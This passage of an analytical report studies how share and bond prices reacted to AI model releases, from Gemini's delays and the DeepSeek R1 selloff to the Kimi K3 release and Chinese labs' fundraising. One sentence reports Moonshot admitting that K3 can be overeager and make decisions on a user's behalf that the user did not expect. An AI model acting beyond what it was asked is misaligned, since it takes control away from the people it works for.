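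Early in the afternoon of 1 October, the shares were down 2% at $338.85, while a fund that tracks the Nasdaq 100 was up 0.54%. Moadel (2026), in *Alphabet Slips After Gemini 4 Argon Launch as Tech Sector Rises*, suggested that the restricted launch contributed to the fall by postponing revenue. If so, this is a better example than the July delay of investors penalizing a lab for caution. The evidence is still weak, because the price was taken mid-session and the t-value is only about −1.8, using a sensitivity of 1.2 and the 1.5% daily noise of the hypothetical company earlier. Investors had also known since July that Gemini 4 was coming, so they may have already priced it in or been disappointed by some detail of the model. wallstreetONLINE's *Alphabet* (2026) noted on 2 October that Argon had still not lifted the share price.

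### Did the share price change what Google did?

Google did speed up its releases. On the earnings call of 22 July, a Barclays analyst asked Sundar Pichai, Alphabet's chief executive, about their slow pace. Pichai answered that the plan for Gemini 4 was to release models "almost at a monthly cadence", according to Sophia and Cai in *Pichai pushes back on claims Google is losing ground in AI race*. Google then beat that pace, releasing four versions of Gemini 4 in about 50 days, according to *谷歌连发“王炸”模型，逆袭背后秘诀何在？* (2026) by 财联社, a Chinese financial news agency.

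This exchange is the most direct link between investors and release timing in Alphabet's case. Six days after a sharp fall, an analyst complained about the pace and Sundar Pichai, the chief executive, publicly promised a faster one. The promise may have put pressure on the engineers, because breaking it would be embarrassing. But Pichai was describing a plan that Google already had, and there is no evidence that Google changed it after 16 July.

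The push for speed also began before the shares fell. *Exclusive-Inside the Google executive moves that led to its big AI reshuffle* (Cai, 2026) reported that Sergey Brin, Google's co-founder, told hundreds of employees at a meeting in April 2026 that Google DeepMind had to move faster. Brin was reacting to Anthropic's powerful Claude Mythos model, which had just been previewed. Alphabet's investors were content at the time, and the shares reached a 52-week high of $402.62 in May.

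On 5 August Google reorganized the lab. Hassabis gave up day-to-day control to his deputy, Koray Kavukcuoglu, and several leading researchers left to found a start-up. Pichai and Hassabis told staff about the changes in a memo published that day, *The next chapter of our AI momentum*, in which Pichai wrote: "We have to accelerate all this work and stay focused on the AI frontier." Neither mentioned the share price, though executives would be unlikely to do so in a public memo. Axios' *Google's AI leadership shuffle* (2026) noted that Google did not attribute the change to late models either. Cai interviewed seven people who knew about Gemini's development, and their accounts are more informative. They connected the reorganization with Google's effort to overtake its rivals, and several said Kavukcuoglu had been gaining influence since 2025, well before the summer's losses.

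Google reorganized its AI teams after three falls in Alphabet's share price, but the timing alone doesn't show that the falls caused the reorganizations. Google merged its two AI labs in April 2023, about ten weeks after the Bard fall. In April 2024, less than two months after the fall over Gemini's images, Pichai moved more model-building teams into Google DeepMind to "accelerate this progress", as TipRanks reported. The 2026 reorganization came three weeks after the July fall. Each time, Google was also trying to catch up with a competitor. Cai reports in *Google shakes up AI leadership as DeepMind chief shifts role* that the 2023 merger followed the launch of ChatGPT, which had caught Google off guard. Large reorganizations also take time to prepare, so three weeks is a short time for the July fall to have led to the 2026 one.

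Fundraising, one of the ways a share price can affect a lab, mattered more than usual for Alphabet because in 2026 it planned to sell about $85 billion of new shares. Even so, the 4.4% fall would have made little difference. The new shares would have been about 1.9% of the company at the old price and about 2.0% at the lower price. Outside shareholders also could not force Pichai to hurry, and one of the controlling founders was already demanding speed.

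Staff pay may have mattered more, through the value of other companies' shares. *How stalled models, missed deadlines, and staff burnout led to the unraveling* (Nolan, 2026) reports that, according to employees, colleagues were leaving for labs that had not yet gone public, hoping that shares in those labs would make them rich. Google offered some people large retention bonuses. One engineer who had been working 60-hour weeks for a long time said that people pushed themselves "because it is a race". High valuations for OpenAI and Anthropic could have put pressure on Google even if its own share price had not moved.

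Kavukcuoglu attributed the faster releases to AI systems that help researchers design, train and debug the next models, as reported in The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026). If he is right, Google might have released models more often in the autumn regardless of what investors thought.

### Haste or readiness

Google did not rush out Gemini 3.5 Pro, contrary to the race model's prediction. It faced competition from OpenAI, Anthropic and China, its shares had fallen 4.4% and then 7.1%, and it could have shipped the model, which was already in testing. On 10 August, after three missed deadlines, the model was still unreleased. Google then restricted initial access to Argon, although analysts had complained all summer about slow releases. It may have shortened its tests for the later versions of Gemini 4, but finding out would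 require a record of the tests and the date on which Google finished training each model.

On an investor call about AI responsibility, Alphabet described its Frontier Safety Framework, under which new dangerous capabilities trigger safety reviews in proportion to the risk. An investor relations manager on the call asked how the company balances safety with the pace of innovation.

The share prices do not show that investors simply prefer speed. Investors might reward whatever comes out first or whatever works best, and the table compares these two rules.

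| News | If investors wanted speed | If investors wanted quality | What the shares did |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bard shown early, with an error (February 2023) | Up | Down | Down 7.7% |
| Faulty image feature paused (February 2024) | Down | Down | Held up for two days, then down about 4.4% |
| Gemini 3 released, with strong scores (November 2025) | Up | Up | Up 11% over five days |
| Gemini 3.5 Pro late because of weak coding (July 2026) | Down | Down | Down 4.4% |
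| Gemini 4 Argon strong, but restricted (September 2026) | Down | Up | Down 2% during the next day |

Three of the five cases fit both rules, and the other two point in opposite directions. The Bard case suggests that investors punish a product shown before it is ready, and the Argon case suggests that they dislike waiting for one that is ready. The Bard fall is much larger and clearer, but fear of Microsoft could have caused it as easily as the error did. Losses have coincided with both lateness and public error, but in both kinds of case investors were also learning that Google's AI was worse than they had thought.

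None of the five shows whether investors care about safety when quality and speed are the same. Google's release of Gemini 2.5 Pro in late March 2025 might have shown this. Google said the model led common benchmarks, but released it without the safety report that critics thought it had promised to governments. Nolan and Kahn (2025) reported the omission on 9 April. US stocks rose more than 9% that day because the president had paused most of his new tariffs, which would have hidden any reaction to the missing report.

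Alphabet's shares lost more on the day after it raised its spending plans than on the day of the Gemini delay, even though Pichai had just promised faster releases. 财联社 reported an even larger one-day loss in October, of nearly $500 billion, and again blamed fear of the company's spending. Investors may want Google to catch up, but they have also sold its shares over spending on the data centers it needs to do so. A manager who followed the share price closely would have reason both to release models sooner and to spend less on building them.

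## The January 2025 DeepSeek selloff and the Kimi K3 release of July 2026

In January 2025 DeepSeek, an affiliate of a Chinese hedge fund, released R1, a model that rivaled the best American models and seemed to have cost very little to train. Investors began to wonder whether the whole industry was spending too much on AI, as Alphabet's investors would worry about that company in 2026. A week after the release, Nvidia, the main supplier of AI chips, lost $589 billion of market value in a day, more than any company had lost before. In July 2026 another Chinese lab, Moonshot AI, released Kimi K3. Stock indexes fell by about as much as they had after R1, but this time other Chinese labs lost the most. Both models are open-weight, so anyone can download the trained parameters and run them.

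### From release to selloff

DeepSeek released R1 on Monday 20 January 2025, a public holiday in the US, so American investors could not trade on the news until Tuesday. Nvidia's shares still rose about 7% between 17 and 23 January. Part of the reason was probably Stargate, a plan by OpenAI, SoftBank and Oracle to spend $500 billion on data centers, which President Trump presented at the White House on 21 January.

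Nvidia slipped 3% on Friday 24 January and fell 17% on Monday. *Nvidia sheds $589 billion in market cap on DeepSeek concerns* (2025) attributed the fall to doubts about the industry's heavy spending on infrastructure. Fortune (2025) reported that at one point Broadcom, another chip designer, was down more than 19% and the US-listed shares of TSMC, which makes Nvidia's chips, were down more than 15%. Dell, Oracle and Super Micro, which build or run data centers, each fell at least 8.7%, according to NBC DFW. Nvidia rose about 9% on Tuesday.

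Far more people had heard of the model by Monday 27 January, though it had not changed over the weekend. DeepSeek's app had overtaken ChatGPT at the top of Apple's US app store by then, and *Group dynamics of engagement with AI topics on Bluesky* (2026) treats that day as the peak of public attention. Taboga (2026), in *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1*, dates the market reaction to 24–27 January, after the first adoption figures and outside analyses had circulated. Investors may have been slow to understand a technical release, or they may have understood it at once and waited to see whether anyone would use it.

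An event study of the first two trading days after the release would therefore have found a gain for Nvidia. Its 17% fall on the Monday was far outside ordinary noise. The S&P 500 fell 1.5% that day, so if Nvidia had a market sensitivity of 2 and daily noise of 3%, its expected return was −3%, its abnormal return −14% and its t-value −4.7. This calculation understates the shock, because Nvidia's own fall accounts for about 1.1 of the 1.5 percentage points that the index lost.

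### What the training cost covered

The widely repeated figure of $5.576 million came from DeepSeek's technical report on V3, R1's base model. DeepSeek published the report on 27 December 2024, a month before the selloff. It calculated the figure by multiplying the 2.788 million hours of chip time used to train V3 by an assumed rental price of $2 an hour.

The total leaves out earlier research and trial runs, as DeepSeek stated. It also leaves out salaries, the cost of buying the chips, and the further training that turned V3 into R1. SemiAnalysis, a chip research firm, soon afterwards estimated that DeepSeek's servers, including the chips, cost about $1.6 billion. The further training was mainly reinforcement learning, in which a model practices on problems and training strengthens whatever led to good answers. Investors who sold in January did not know the computing cost of that stage,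 which DeepSeek first disclosed in September 2025 and put at about $294,000.

The fair comparison for the $5.6 million is the computing cost of other single training runs. Taboga cites Stanford's AI Index, which estimated $79 million for GPT-4, $170 million for Meta's Llama 3.1 405B and $192 million for Google's Gemini 1.0 Ultra. On these figures, V3 was 14 to 34 times cheaper. Some of the gap arose because OpenAI had trained GPT-4 in 2022, and the cost of reaching a given level of capability had been falling for every lab. People were misled by comparing the $5.6 million with the tens of billions of dollars that American companies were spending each year on data centers. That spending covers research, many models and answering customers' questions, as well as training runs.

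Investors still had a reason to connect the number with Nvidia. Demand for chips is the amount of AI work people want done times the chips needed for each unit of work. R1 appeared to need fewer chips both to train and to run. DeepSeek charged $2.19 per million tokens of output (a token is a word or part of one), against $60 for OpenAI's o1-preview. If each unit of work needs a tenth of the chips, demand for chips falls by 90% unless people want more work done, and the amount of work has to grow tenfold to keep demand level.

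By this arithmetic, the selloff was less extreme than it looked. If investors believed in a permanent tenfold saving and valued Nvidia in proportion to its future chip sales, a 17% fall means they expected the amount of AI work to grow 8.3 times in response, leaving chip sales at 83% of their former level. They could equally have thought that a tenfold saving with no extra use was possible but unlikely.

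The share prices of companies that buy the chips hint at the same reasoning. Meta's shares rose 1.9% that Monday and Amazon's rose 0.2%. Cheaper AI is good for a company like Meta, which pays for computing and sells advertising, but its shares should have fallen too if investors had decided that AI was worth less.

### Chinese shares after R1

Li's *Impact of the DeepSeek-R1 Model Launch* is an event study of R1 for mainland China. It models the expected returns of 152 listed companies in the AI supply chain, using each one's normal relationship to the CSI 300, an index of large mainland companies, estimated over 120 trading days. From release day through the tenth trading day after it, the companies' cumulative abnormal return averaged 5.9% (t = 15.2).

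The t-value is much too high because Li counted each company once for every day in the window, turning 152 companies over eleven days into 1,672 observations. Counting each company once reduces the t-value to about 4.6. That is still too high, because the companies' returns cover the same days, and any other news that favored Chinese technology shares would have lifted them together.

The result mostly did not hold when Li repeated the test with the CSI 1000, an index of smaller companies that probably resemble the sample more closely, although Li concluded that it did. The eleven-day return shrinks to 1.1%, with a t-value of about 0.9 when each company is counted only once. The 21-day return goes from a gain of 3.6% to a loss of 4.2%. The study therefore leaves open whether R1 lifted Chinese AI shares as a whole or smaller technology shares were simply doing well.

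The gap between companies that supply computing power and those that build applications is too large to dismiss so easily. The 38 suppliers, such as makers of chips and servers, gained 15.1% in the eleven-day window and 28.7% over 21 days. The 99 application builders gained 4.9% and then lost it. Judging by the American selloff, a model that needs fewer chips should have hurt Chinese suppliers too. Investors may have expected a Chinese lab's success to bring business to Chinese suppliers even if the world needed fewer chips overall. After Kimi K3's release, shares in SMIC, China's largest chip manufacturer, also rose, by as much as 5.4% on 20 July 2026, according to ChinaTechNews' *Moonshot is creating new winners and losers in the AI trade* (2026).

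### Kimi K3 compared with R1

Taboga, an economist at the Bank of Italy, set the price changes around the two releases side by side:

| | After R1 (24–27 January 2025) | After K3 (15–17 July 2026) |
|---|---|---|
| S&P 500 | −1.5% | −1.5% |
| Nasdaq 100 | −3.0% | −3.1% |
| SOX index of chip stocks | −9.1% | −5.8% |
| Nvidia | −17.0% | −4.6% |
| Alphabet | −4.2% | −6.5% |
| Meta | +1.9% | −5.2% |
| Alibaba | +2.9% | −0.7% |
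| Zhipu | not yet listed | −35.1% |
| MiniMax | not yet listed | −17.1% |

His explanation is that investors learned different things from the two models. R1 suggested that AI needed fewer chips. K3 had 2.8 trillion parameters, four times as many as R1, and a correspondingly high price. Moonshot charged $15 per million output tokens, compared with $30 for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and $50 for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, but K3 used about twice as many tokens as a typical model to answer the same questions. Running the testing company Artificial Analysis's full set of benchmarks on K3 cost $2,437, about 29% less than on GPT-5.6 Sol, and K3 was the slowest of the six models that Taboga compared. It ranked third for capability. K3 therefore gave customers another strong model at roughly the market price, which mainly hurts the companies that sell the closest substitutes.

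Zhipu was the company most obviously exposed to K3, since its GLM-5.2 had been the highest-scoring open-weight model until K3 appeared. Its shares fell even though GLM-5.2 was far cheaper to run than K3, at $712 for the same set of benchmarks. Alibaba, Tencent and Xiaomi also run labs that publish open-weight models, but they have other large businesses, and their shares moved by less than 4% in either direction.

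Taboga warns that all these figures are unadjusted returns, and that a lot of other news could have affected them. Both windows were during an earnings season. In July 2026 investors were also marking down chip stocks for other reasons, and the war between the US and Iran had flared up again. He adds that the models' effect could have been larger than the falls, because other news could have been holding prices up. Alphabet's loss includes the 4.4% fall on the day of the Gemini delay.

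The two Nvidia figures differ much more clearly after a rough adjustment for the market than they do in the table. Using the same sensitivity and noise as before, Nvidia's abnormal return in July 2026 was about −1.6% over two days, with a t-value of −0.4, which is within the stock's normal variation.

The timing of the release points the same way. Moonshot released K3 in the early hours of 17 July in Beijing, according to Huxiu's *智谱暴跌，Kimi只是导火索* (2026). That was the afternoon of 16 July in New York, so American investors had at most a few hours to trade on it that day. CFi.CN's *Moonshot K3模型性能逼近美顶尖AI 低价震撼市场芯片股大跌* (2026), published just after the US close on 17 July, reported that Nvidia fell 1.2% and the Nasdaq 100 fell 1% that day. If those are closing figures, about two-thirds or more of each fall in Taboga's table came on 16 July, much of it probably before anyone had seen the model.

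CFi.CN disagreed that K3 was expensive, describing its price as far below what the market had expected. It also reported that TSMC fell 7% and SoftBank, a large investor in OpenAI, fell 9%. Some investors may have sold because they remembered R1, before checking K3's price.

Anthropic and OpenAI were not publicly traded, so Taboga used futures that traders on cryptocurrency exchanges had created to bet on the companies' eventual listing prices. Anthropic's futures fell 1.8% and OpenAI's fell 5.0%. Tony Sycamore, an analyst at the broker IG, said that K3 had reduced estimates of the two companies' combined value by $314 billion. That is hard to reconcile with the futures prices, because 5% of OpenAI's $852 billion is $43 billion, and Anthropic would have had to be worth $15 trillion for a 1.8% fall to account for the rest. Sycamore was speaking after a weekend, and these exchanges trade through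 weekends, so he may have measured a later and larger fall. The markets are so thin that both estimates deserve little weight.

### Two companies that are little more than a lab

Zhipu (also known as Z.ai) and MiniMax both listed in Hong Kong in January 2026. They sell access to their models and not much else, so their share prices reflect a lab's position in the race more directly than any others at the time. Alphabet's and Meta's share prices also respond to news about advertising and cloud computing.

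| Date in 2026 | News | Zhipu | MiniMax |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 June | Zhipu opens GLM-5.2 to all its coding subscribers | up 37% during the day | up 2% during the day |
| 17 June | Zhipu releases the weights of GLM-5.2 | +12.6% | – |
| 18 June | Zhipu's planned Shanghai listing moves forward | +26.1% | – |
| 17 July | Moonshot releases Kimi K3 | −28.5% | −15.6% |
| 20 July | Next trading day | −19.6% | – |
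| 20 October | MiniMax's first trading day after releasing M3.1 Flash | – | rose, then hit a record low |

Zhipu's large rise one Monday in June could have been a bet on GLM-5.2 or on the sudden absence of its best competitor. *Zhipu AI's stock rockets after Chinese firm makes GLM-5.2 open source* (Chang, 2026) noted that a subscription cost a tenth of what Anthropic charged for its premium plans. US export controls had also just hit Anthropic's two strongest models, Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5, and TMTPost's *大模型港股走强，智谱一度涨超40%* reported that Chinese developers had moved quickly to open up their own models in response. MiniMax gained only 2% that day, which suggests that investors were choosing a particular model rather than buying any Chinese lab.

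The rise later that week is just as hard to attribute to one cause. Caixin's *智谱科创板IPO辅导验收 新模型刺激市值破9300亿港元* (2026) reported both the new model and progress toward a second listing in Shanghai. Zhipu's market value passed HK$1 trillion (about $128 billion) on 22 June, and *Zhipu AI market cap tops HK$1 trillion after GLM-5.2 release* (Feng, 2026) pointed to GLM-5.2's second place on Code Arena, a leaderboard for web programming. By then the shares had risen about twentyfold in five months, or nearly 3% per trading day. No estimation window can give a sensible expected return for such a stock, so nobody can say how much of a 12.6% gain was abnormal.

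Zhipu's July fall has a clearer trigger, but its size depends on the days counted. TechWeb's *智谱跌超28% MiniMax跌超15%* (2026) reported a loss of 28.49% on 17 July, Hong Kong's first trading day after K3's release. Taboga's figure of 35.1% also includes 16 July, when Zhipu must have lost about 9% before the release. Counting 17 and 20 July instead gives a two-day loss of 42%, or more than HK$300 billion.

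Huxiu argued that K3 only triggered the fall. The first group of early investors had become free to sell their shares in early July, Zhipu had just issued new shares, and Moonshot's plan to list meant investors would soon have another Chinese lab to buy. After the fall, Zhipu still traded at 53 times its annual recurring revenue (a month's subscription and contract income scaled up to a year), compared with 34 times for OpenAI and 16 for Anthropic. A share price that high depends almost entirely on hopes for later years, so a better model from a competitor can remove a large part of it even if the company loses no customers that week.

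In October, MiniMax released M3.1 Flash, its first new text model in more than four months, and promoted it mainly as a way to save money, with the overall cost of use down 70%. Its shares rose at first and then fell to HK$168.3, their lowest since listing, according to Caixin's *MiniMax沉寂4个多月后再发新文本模型 大幅降价抢性价比市场* (2026). Two days later they closed below their issue price of HK$165. Both companies' shares fell sharply again when Moonshot released an improved K3 later that month, according to IT-Times' *KI-Markt im Umbruch* (2026).

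These investors bought after the release of a model that ranked second in the world and sold after the release of one that was only cheaper, so a new model is not enough to please them. If that pattern is general, the market rewards a lab for its rank, which the lab can lose because of what a competitor does. Such a market would resemble the race in *Racing to the Precipice*, where only the highest score wins, more than one that rewards steady improvement. However, three releases from two companies are very weak evidence that the pattern is general.

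Chinese AI developers were also short of money. Huxiu's *MiniMax破发，中国AI追赶美国最难的一关出现了* (2026) cited estimates by the research firm Rhodium Group that seven leading Chinese developers together had recurring revenue of about $10.7 billion, while OpenAI and Anthropic had more than $100 billion. After direct costs, Anthropic kept about 65% of its revenue, Zhipu 26% and MiniMax 18%. By 22 October Zhipu had fallen 85% from its peak and MiniMax 88%, and Eastmoney's *MiniMax破发！大模型价格战白热化 双雄回撤均超八成* (2026) linked the declines to an intensifying price war. Because the declines lasted so long, the K3 release explains only part of them.

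### What a strong release was worth

Zhipu used the June rise in its share price to raise money. *Zhipu share sale* (Dina, 2026) reported on 24 June that the company was considering selling new shares. On 9 July, three weeks after the release of GLM-5.2's weights, it offered 19.8 million shares at HK$1,588 each, 13% below the previous close. It aimed to raise HK$31.4 billion for hardware and research, compared with the HK$4.9 billion raised in its January listing. The shares rose as much as 9% that morning, according to *Shares soar as Zhipu AI and Iluvatar CoreX launch secondary placements* (Cao, 2026).

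The timing greatly affected how much Zhipu could raise. After two days of trading on the K3 news, its shares stood at about HK$890. With the same discount, Zhipu would then have had to issue about 40 million shares, twice as many, to raise the same sum. By October, when the price was HK$461, the original 19.8 million shares would have brought in about HK$8 billion. This is the clearest case so far of a share price affecting a lab through its cost of capital. The company released a model, its shares rose, and within a month it had the money for more computing power. Anthropic's troubles and the scarcity of listed labs had also inflated the share price.

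Private investors rewarded Moonshot. It had raised $500 million at the end of 2025, more than $700 million in February 2026 and about $2 billion in May. Three days after K3's release, *Moonshot plans to list in Hong Kong within six months* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported the listing plan and a funding round that valued the company at more than $30 billion. By early September it had filed confidentially for the listing, and China Money Network's *Moonshot AI Firm Files for Hong Kong IPO, Eyes $3 Billion Raise* (2026) gave a valuation of $50 billion. Raising $3 billion would mean giving up about 6% of the company at that valuation, compared with about a tenth at $30 billion.

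According to ChinaTechNews' *China’s Moonshot plans IPO in 6 months after AI breakthrough* (2026), Moonshot had been preparing to list before it released K3, so the release did not cause the listing plan. The company judged the moment right because its recurring revenue had reached $300 million in June, up from $200 million in April. The rise in its valuation is easier to connect with K3, but customers had reacted as well as investors. Daily sales rose at least sixfold, according to Tech星球's *唐杰杨植麟师徒对决* (2026). Investors would pay more for a company with that sales growth even without excitement over a leaderboard.

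Within days, demand for K3 exceeded Moonshot's computing power and the company had to stop taking new subscribers, as Caixin's *Kimi新发模型K3暂停新用户订阅 其他大模型公司股价下挫* (2026) reported. Moonshot was considering listing on a second exchange partly because it needed cash, according to Ruberry's *Chinese AI startup Moonshot reportedly eyes Hong Kong, Shanghai dual-listing* (2026). A strong release can thus increase a lab's need for investors just when it is most attractive to them.

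Moonshot's valuation rose even though the company had disclosed weaknesses in K3. Moonshot opened its announcement by admitting that K3 still trailed the world's best models. It also acknowledged that when a request was ambiguous, K3 could be too eager and make decisions on the user's behalf that the user had not expected. Investors may have given Moonshot credit for candor or may not have cared about the second admission, and it is impossible to tell which from a private valuation.

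### What companies did afterwards

OpenAI responded to R1 on the day of the selloff. In a post on X, its chief executive, Sam Altman, called the model impressive, welcomed the new competition and wrote that "we will pull up some releases," a rare open admission that a rival was making a lab hurry.

It is harder to find a release whose date changed. OpenAI launched o3-mini, a small reasoning model, on 31 January, four days after the post. But it had said in December that the model would arrive around the end of January, and on 17 January Altman had written that outside safety testing was finished and the launch was a couple of weeks away. OpenAI released a research tool called deep research on 2 February, but had given no earlier public date to compare. In April the Financial Times reported that OpenAI was giving some testers only days to look for dangers in new models, where it had once allowed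 months, and connected this with competitive pressure. The race models predict this kind of change. But by then OpenAI was competing with Google, Anthropic and xAI as well as DeepSeek, and the report did not attribute the change to R1 or to share prices.

OpenAI also changed its mind about open weights. Altman wrote on 31 January that the company had been "on the wrong side of history", and in August 2025 it released the gpt-oss models, its first open-weight language models since 2019. Taboga counts these among the American answers to Chinese competition, along with Google's Gemma and Nvidia's Nemotron. Gemma fits poorly, because Google released the first version in February 2024, almost a year before R1. OpenAI's decision matters for safety because a developer cannot recall weights once people have downloaded them. In July 2025 Altman postponed the release to allow more safety tests, which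 a company that put speed above everything else would not have done.

The large technology companies had a chance to cut their spending within days of the selloff, as they were about to report earnings:

- **Microsoft** had said on 3 January that it would spend about $80 billion on AI data centers in its financial year to June 2025, and kept to the plan on 29 January.
- **Meta** had announced $60 billion to $65 billion for 2025 on 24 January, the Friday before the fall, and also kept to it on 29 January.
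- **Alphabet** announced about $75 billion on 4 February, when analysts had expected less than $60 billion.
- **Amazon** indicated about $100 billion on 6 February, up from $83 billion in 2024.

None of the four companies cut its spending plans, and Alphabet's were well above forecasts. The companies had been working on these budgets for months, so it is hard to tell from the figures whether R1 changed their thinking slightly. But managers could have cut the budgets at this point if the $589 billion fall in Nvidia's value had persuaded them that they were buying too many chips.

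Nvidia's sales kept rising, from $44 billion in the quarter to April 2025 to $82 billion in the same quarter of 2026. Taboga calls this a case of the Jevons paradox, in which using a resource more efficiently leads people to use more of it in total. OpenRouter, a marketplace that passes requests to many different models, handled 0.53 trillion tokens in the week of R1's release, 7.5 trillion a year later and 58 trillion in July 2026. OpenRouter was itself gaining customers, so its growth overstates that of AI use as a whole. Newer models also use more tokens on each task. Still, use clearly grew enough to keep chip demand steady after a tenfold saving, and investors who sold Nvidia on 27 January were wrong about its next fifteen months.

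### The selloff and the new rival

The selloff probably had little effect on the race. It could have slowed it by making data centers harder to finance, but spending and chip sales both grew. It could have sped it up by alarming managers, but the lab that promised to hurry was OpenAI, which was not publicly traded. Altman's post was about DeepSeek and did not mention the market. He wrote it on the day of the selloff, so headlines about Nvidia could have prompted him. Even then, the selloff would have affected when he spoke more than what OpenAI had to do, since R1 was free to download and cost a small fraction of what o1 did.

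The price moves also did not consistently give labs a reason to hurry. After R1's release, chip makers' shareholders lost money, while Meta's gained. A Meta manager guided by the share price would have seen no reason to change anything. The pressure on labs came from customers, who now had a cheaper choice. Lindy, a start-up, reportedly moved all its traffic from Claude to DeepSeek and saved several million dollars.

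The K3 release offers a rough test of whether the size of the market reaction affects how labs respond. Nvidia's share price barely moved relative to the wider market, yet other labs responded as quickly as they had to R1. Anthropic released Claude Opus 5 within days and took first place in the Artificial Analysis ranking, and Google released Gemini 3.6 Flash. If labs were reacting to share prices, their response to K3 should have been weaker than their response to R1. It was not, which suggests they were competing for customers, though they may also have been following schedules set long before.

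No lab can train a frontier model in a few days. Some commentators have guessed that American labs keep finished models in reserve and release them when a competitor catches up, though Taboga found no public evidence for this. If they do, a rival's launch can only shorten the last stage before release, when much of the safety testing happens.

Share prices are more likely to matter to Zhipu. In July it expected to spend the HK$31.4 billion within 18 months, so it will need to raise money again by early 2028 at the latest, and sooner if the Shanghai listing goes ahead. At October's prices, each new share would raise less than a third of what it did in July. The company has seen that a high leaderboard ranking can lift its share price shortly before a share sale, and that a rival can quickly reverse the gain. If Zhipu releases its next flagship model just before it next raises money, and tests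 it less than it tested GLM-5.2, that would be much better evidence of a market-driven race than anything that followed Nvidia's record loss in market value.

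## What happens to stocks and bonds across dozens of model releases

People remember the Bard error and the DeepSeek selloff because prices moved so much, so these cases are a poor guide to how markets usually react to a model release. Taboga compared only two releases, both amid a lot of other market news. Averaging over dozens of releases should cancel out much of the effect of such news. Three recent studies have done this, one with shares and two with government bonds. The research began, however, with a study of a single release.

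### Shares after the release of ChatGPT

OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022. To see which companies' shares responded, Eisfeldt, Schubert and Zhang (2023), in *Generative AI and Firm Values*, rated companies by how much of their employees' work generative AI could do or assist with. They then calculated the return from buying shares in the most exposed companies while betting against the least exposed. This "Artificial-Minus-Human" portfolio earned 5% in two weeks. A later version, *The Labor Impact of Generative AI on Firm Values* (2024), put the gain at 0.44% a day. The gain was larger among companies that owned a lot of data and was separate from any effect of selling AI products.

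Betting on one group of companies against another cancels out news that moves both equally, but not news that moves one more than the other. On the day OpenAI released ChatGPT, Jerome Powell, the chair of the Federal Reserve, signaled that interest rates would soon rise more slowly, and the S&P 500 gained about 3%. Companies that employ mostly office workers may respond more to interest rates than companies that employ mostly cooks and drivers. With only one release, it is hard to rule out that interest rates explain the difference in their returns.

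Eisfeldt and colleagues also looked at the companies' hiring and profits after the release, which were consistent with AI replacing some labor. This evidence is about companies that use AI, and the same check has not been done for companies that develop it.

### Shares of companies exposed to AI use

Borri, Liu and Tsyvinski (2026), in *The Cross-Section of Stock Returns and AI Exposure*, measured exposure from share prices instead of job descriptions. They obtained records from OpenRouter, the marketplace for AI models, covering 380 trillion tokens between January 2024 and April 2026. In May 2026 OpenRouter was handling about 2% of the tokens used worldwide each month. For each week they calculated the growth in tokens, in money spent and in active users, and combined the three into one index, the AI factor. They then fitted this equation to each US company's share price over the previous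 13 weeks:

return = a + b × AI factor + c × market return

The coefficient b is the company's AI beta. A company has a high AI beta if its shares have recently done well in weeks when AI use grew unusually fast. Each week, Borri and colleagues ranked about 3,400 companies by AI beta and split them into fifths.

For their event study, they listed 29 releases by Anthropic, DeepSeek, Google, Meta and OpenAI, which they treated as the frontier labs, and 36 by other developers, including xAI, Alibaba, Mistral and Moonshot. The table shows how much the top fifth beat the bottom fifth from the release day to the fifth trading day after it, with t-values in parentheses.

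| Adjustment | 29 frontier releases | 36 other releases |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.73% (3.3) | 0.98% (2.6) |
| Market | 1.23% (2.1) | 0.71% (1.8) |
| Market, company size, cheapness | 0.73% (1.4) | 0.43% (1.4) |
| The same, plus profitability and investment | 0.75% (1.4) | 0.24% (0.7) |
| The same, plus momentum | 0.93% (1.8) | 0.25% (0.7) |

The lower rows adjust for kinds of company whose shares often move together, such as small companies or cheap ones. Momentum is the tendency of stocks that have recently done well to keep doing well.

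Some of the 1.73% is unrelated to releases. The top fifth beat the bottom fifth by 0.34% a week even in weeks without a frontier release, so about 0.4% would have been normal over these six trading days. How much remains depends heavily on the adjustment. Borri and colleagues highlight the 0.93% in the last row, which is significant only at the 10% level, so chance alone would produce a result this extreme up to one time in ten. The two rows above it are not significant even at that level.

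The response to the other releases was weaker, but the gap could easily be due to chance. Before adjustment, it is 0.75 percentage points, with a standard error of about 0.65 calculated from the t-values.

Prices also moved before release day. Measured from five days before a frontier release, the lead of the top fifth grew to about 3.5%, roughly double its gain measured from release day. Investors may have learned about the models from leaks or early testers. Labs may also prefer to release models when AI-related shares are already rising, in which case the release did not cause the rise.

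A few windows contain market shocks that would be hard to remove by averaging. Meta released Llama 4 on Saturday 5 April 2025, so its window includes the rally after the tariff pause on Wednesday 9 April. OpenAI released GPT-4.1 on 14 April and two more models on 16 April, so their windows overlap by several days.

A high AI beta also doesn't necessarily mean that a company is an AI company. Among companies in the S&P 500, AppLovin, whose software helps app developers advertise, had the highest average beta, and the vaccine maker Moderna had the lowest. AMD, which sells AI chips, was near the bottom. Each estimate uses only 13 weekly observations, so much of any one company's score is probably noise. When Borri and colleagues converted their company scores into scores for occupations, the results had almost no correlation with earlier measures of which jobs AI can do, including the one by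 Eisfeldt and colleagues. Both teams found that exposed companies gained, but they probably counted largely different companies as exposed.

### Treasury yields around thirty releases

A Treasury bond is a loan to the US government. Its yield is the annual return to someone who buys it at today's price and keeps it until the government repays, so yields fall when bond prices rise. The bond pays the same whichever AI company wins, so changes in its yield can help show whether investors expect AI to change the whole economy. A rise in Nvidia's shares, by contrast, could just mean that investors expect the company to sell more chips.

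Andrews and Farboodi (2025), in *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?*, studied bond yields around major releases by Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI. Their July 2026 version covers 30 release dates between November 2022 and December 2025. On average, long-term yields fell around a release, by more than 10 basis points at some maturities, and stayed lower for about six weeks. The decline usually began 10 to 15 trading days before the release. For a bond that pays everything at maturity, a fall of 10 basis points raises the price by about 1% if the bond matures in ten years and about 3% if it matures in thirty.

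Yields move for many reasons, so Andrews and Farboodi needed to know how often 30 arbitrary dates would show a fall this large. They used a permutation test:

1. Replace the real release dates with random trading days, keeping the number in each year the same (one in 2022, six in 2023, seven in 2024 and sixteen in 2025).
2. Measure the average change in yields around the random dates.
3. Repeat this 5,000 times.
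4. Count how many of the random sets gave a result as extreme as the real one, and double the share to allow for moves in either direction.

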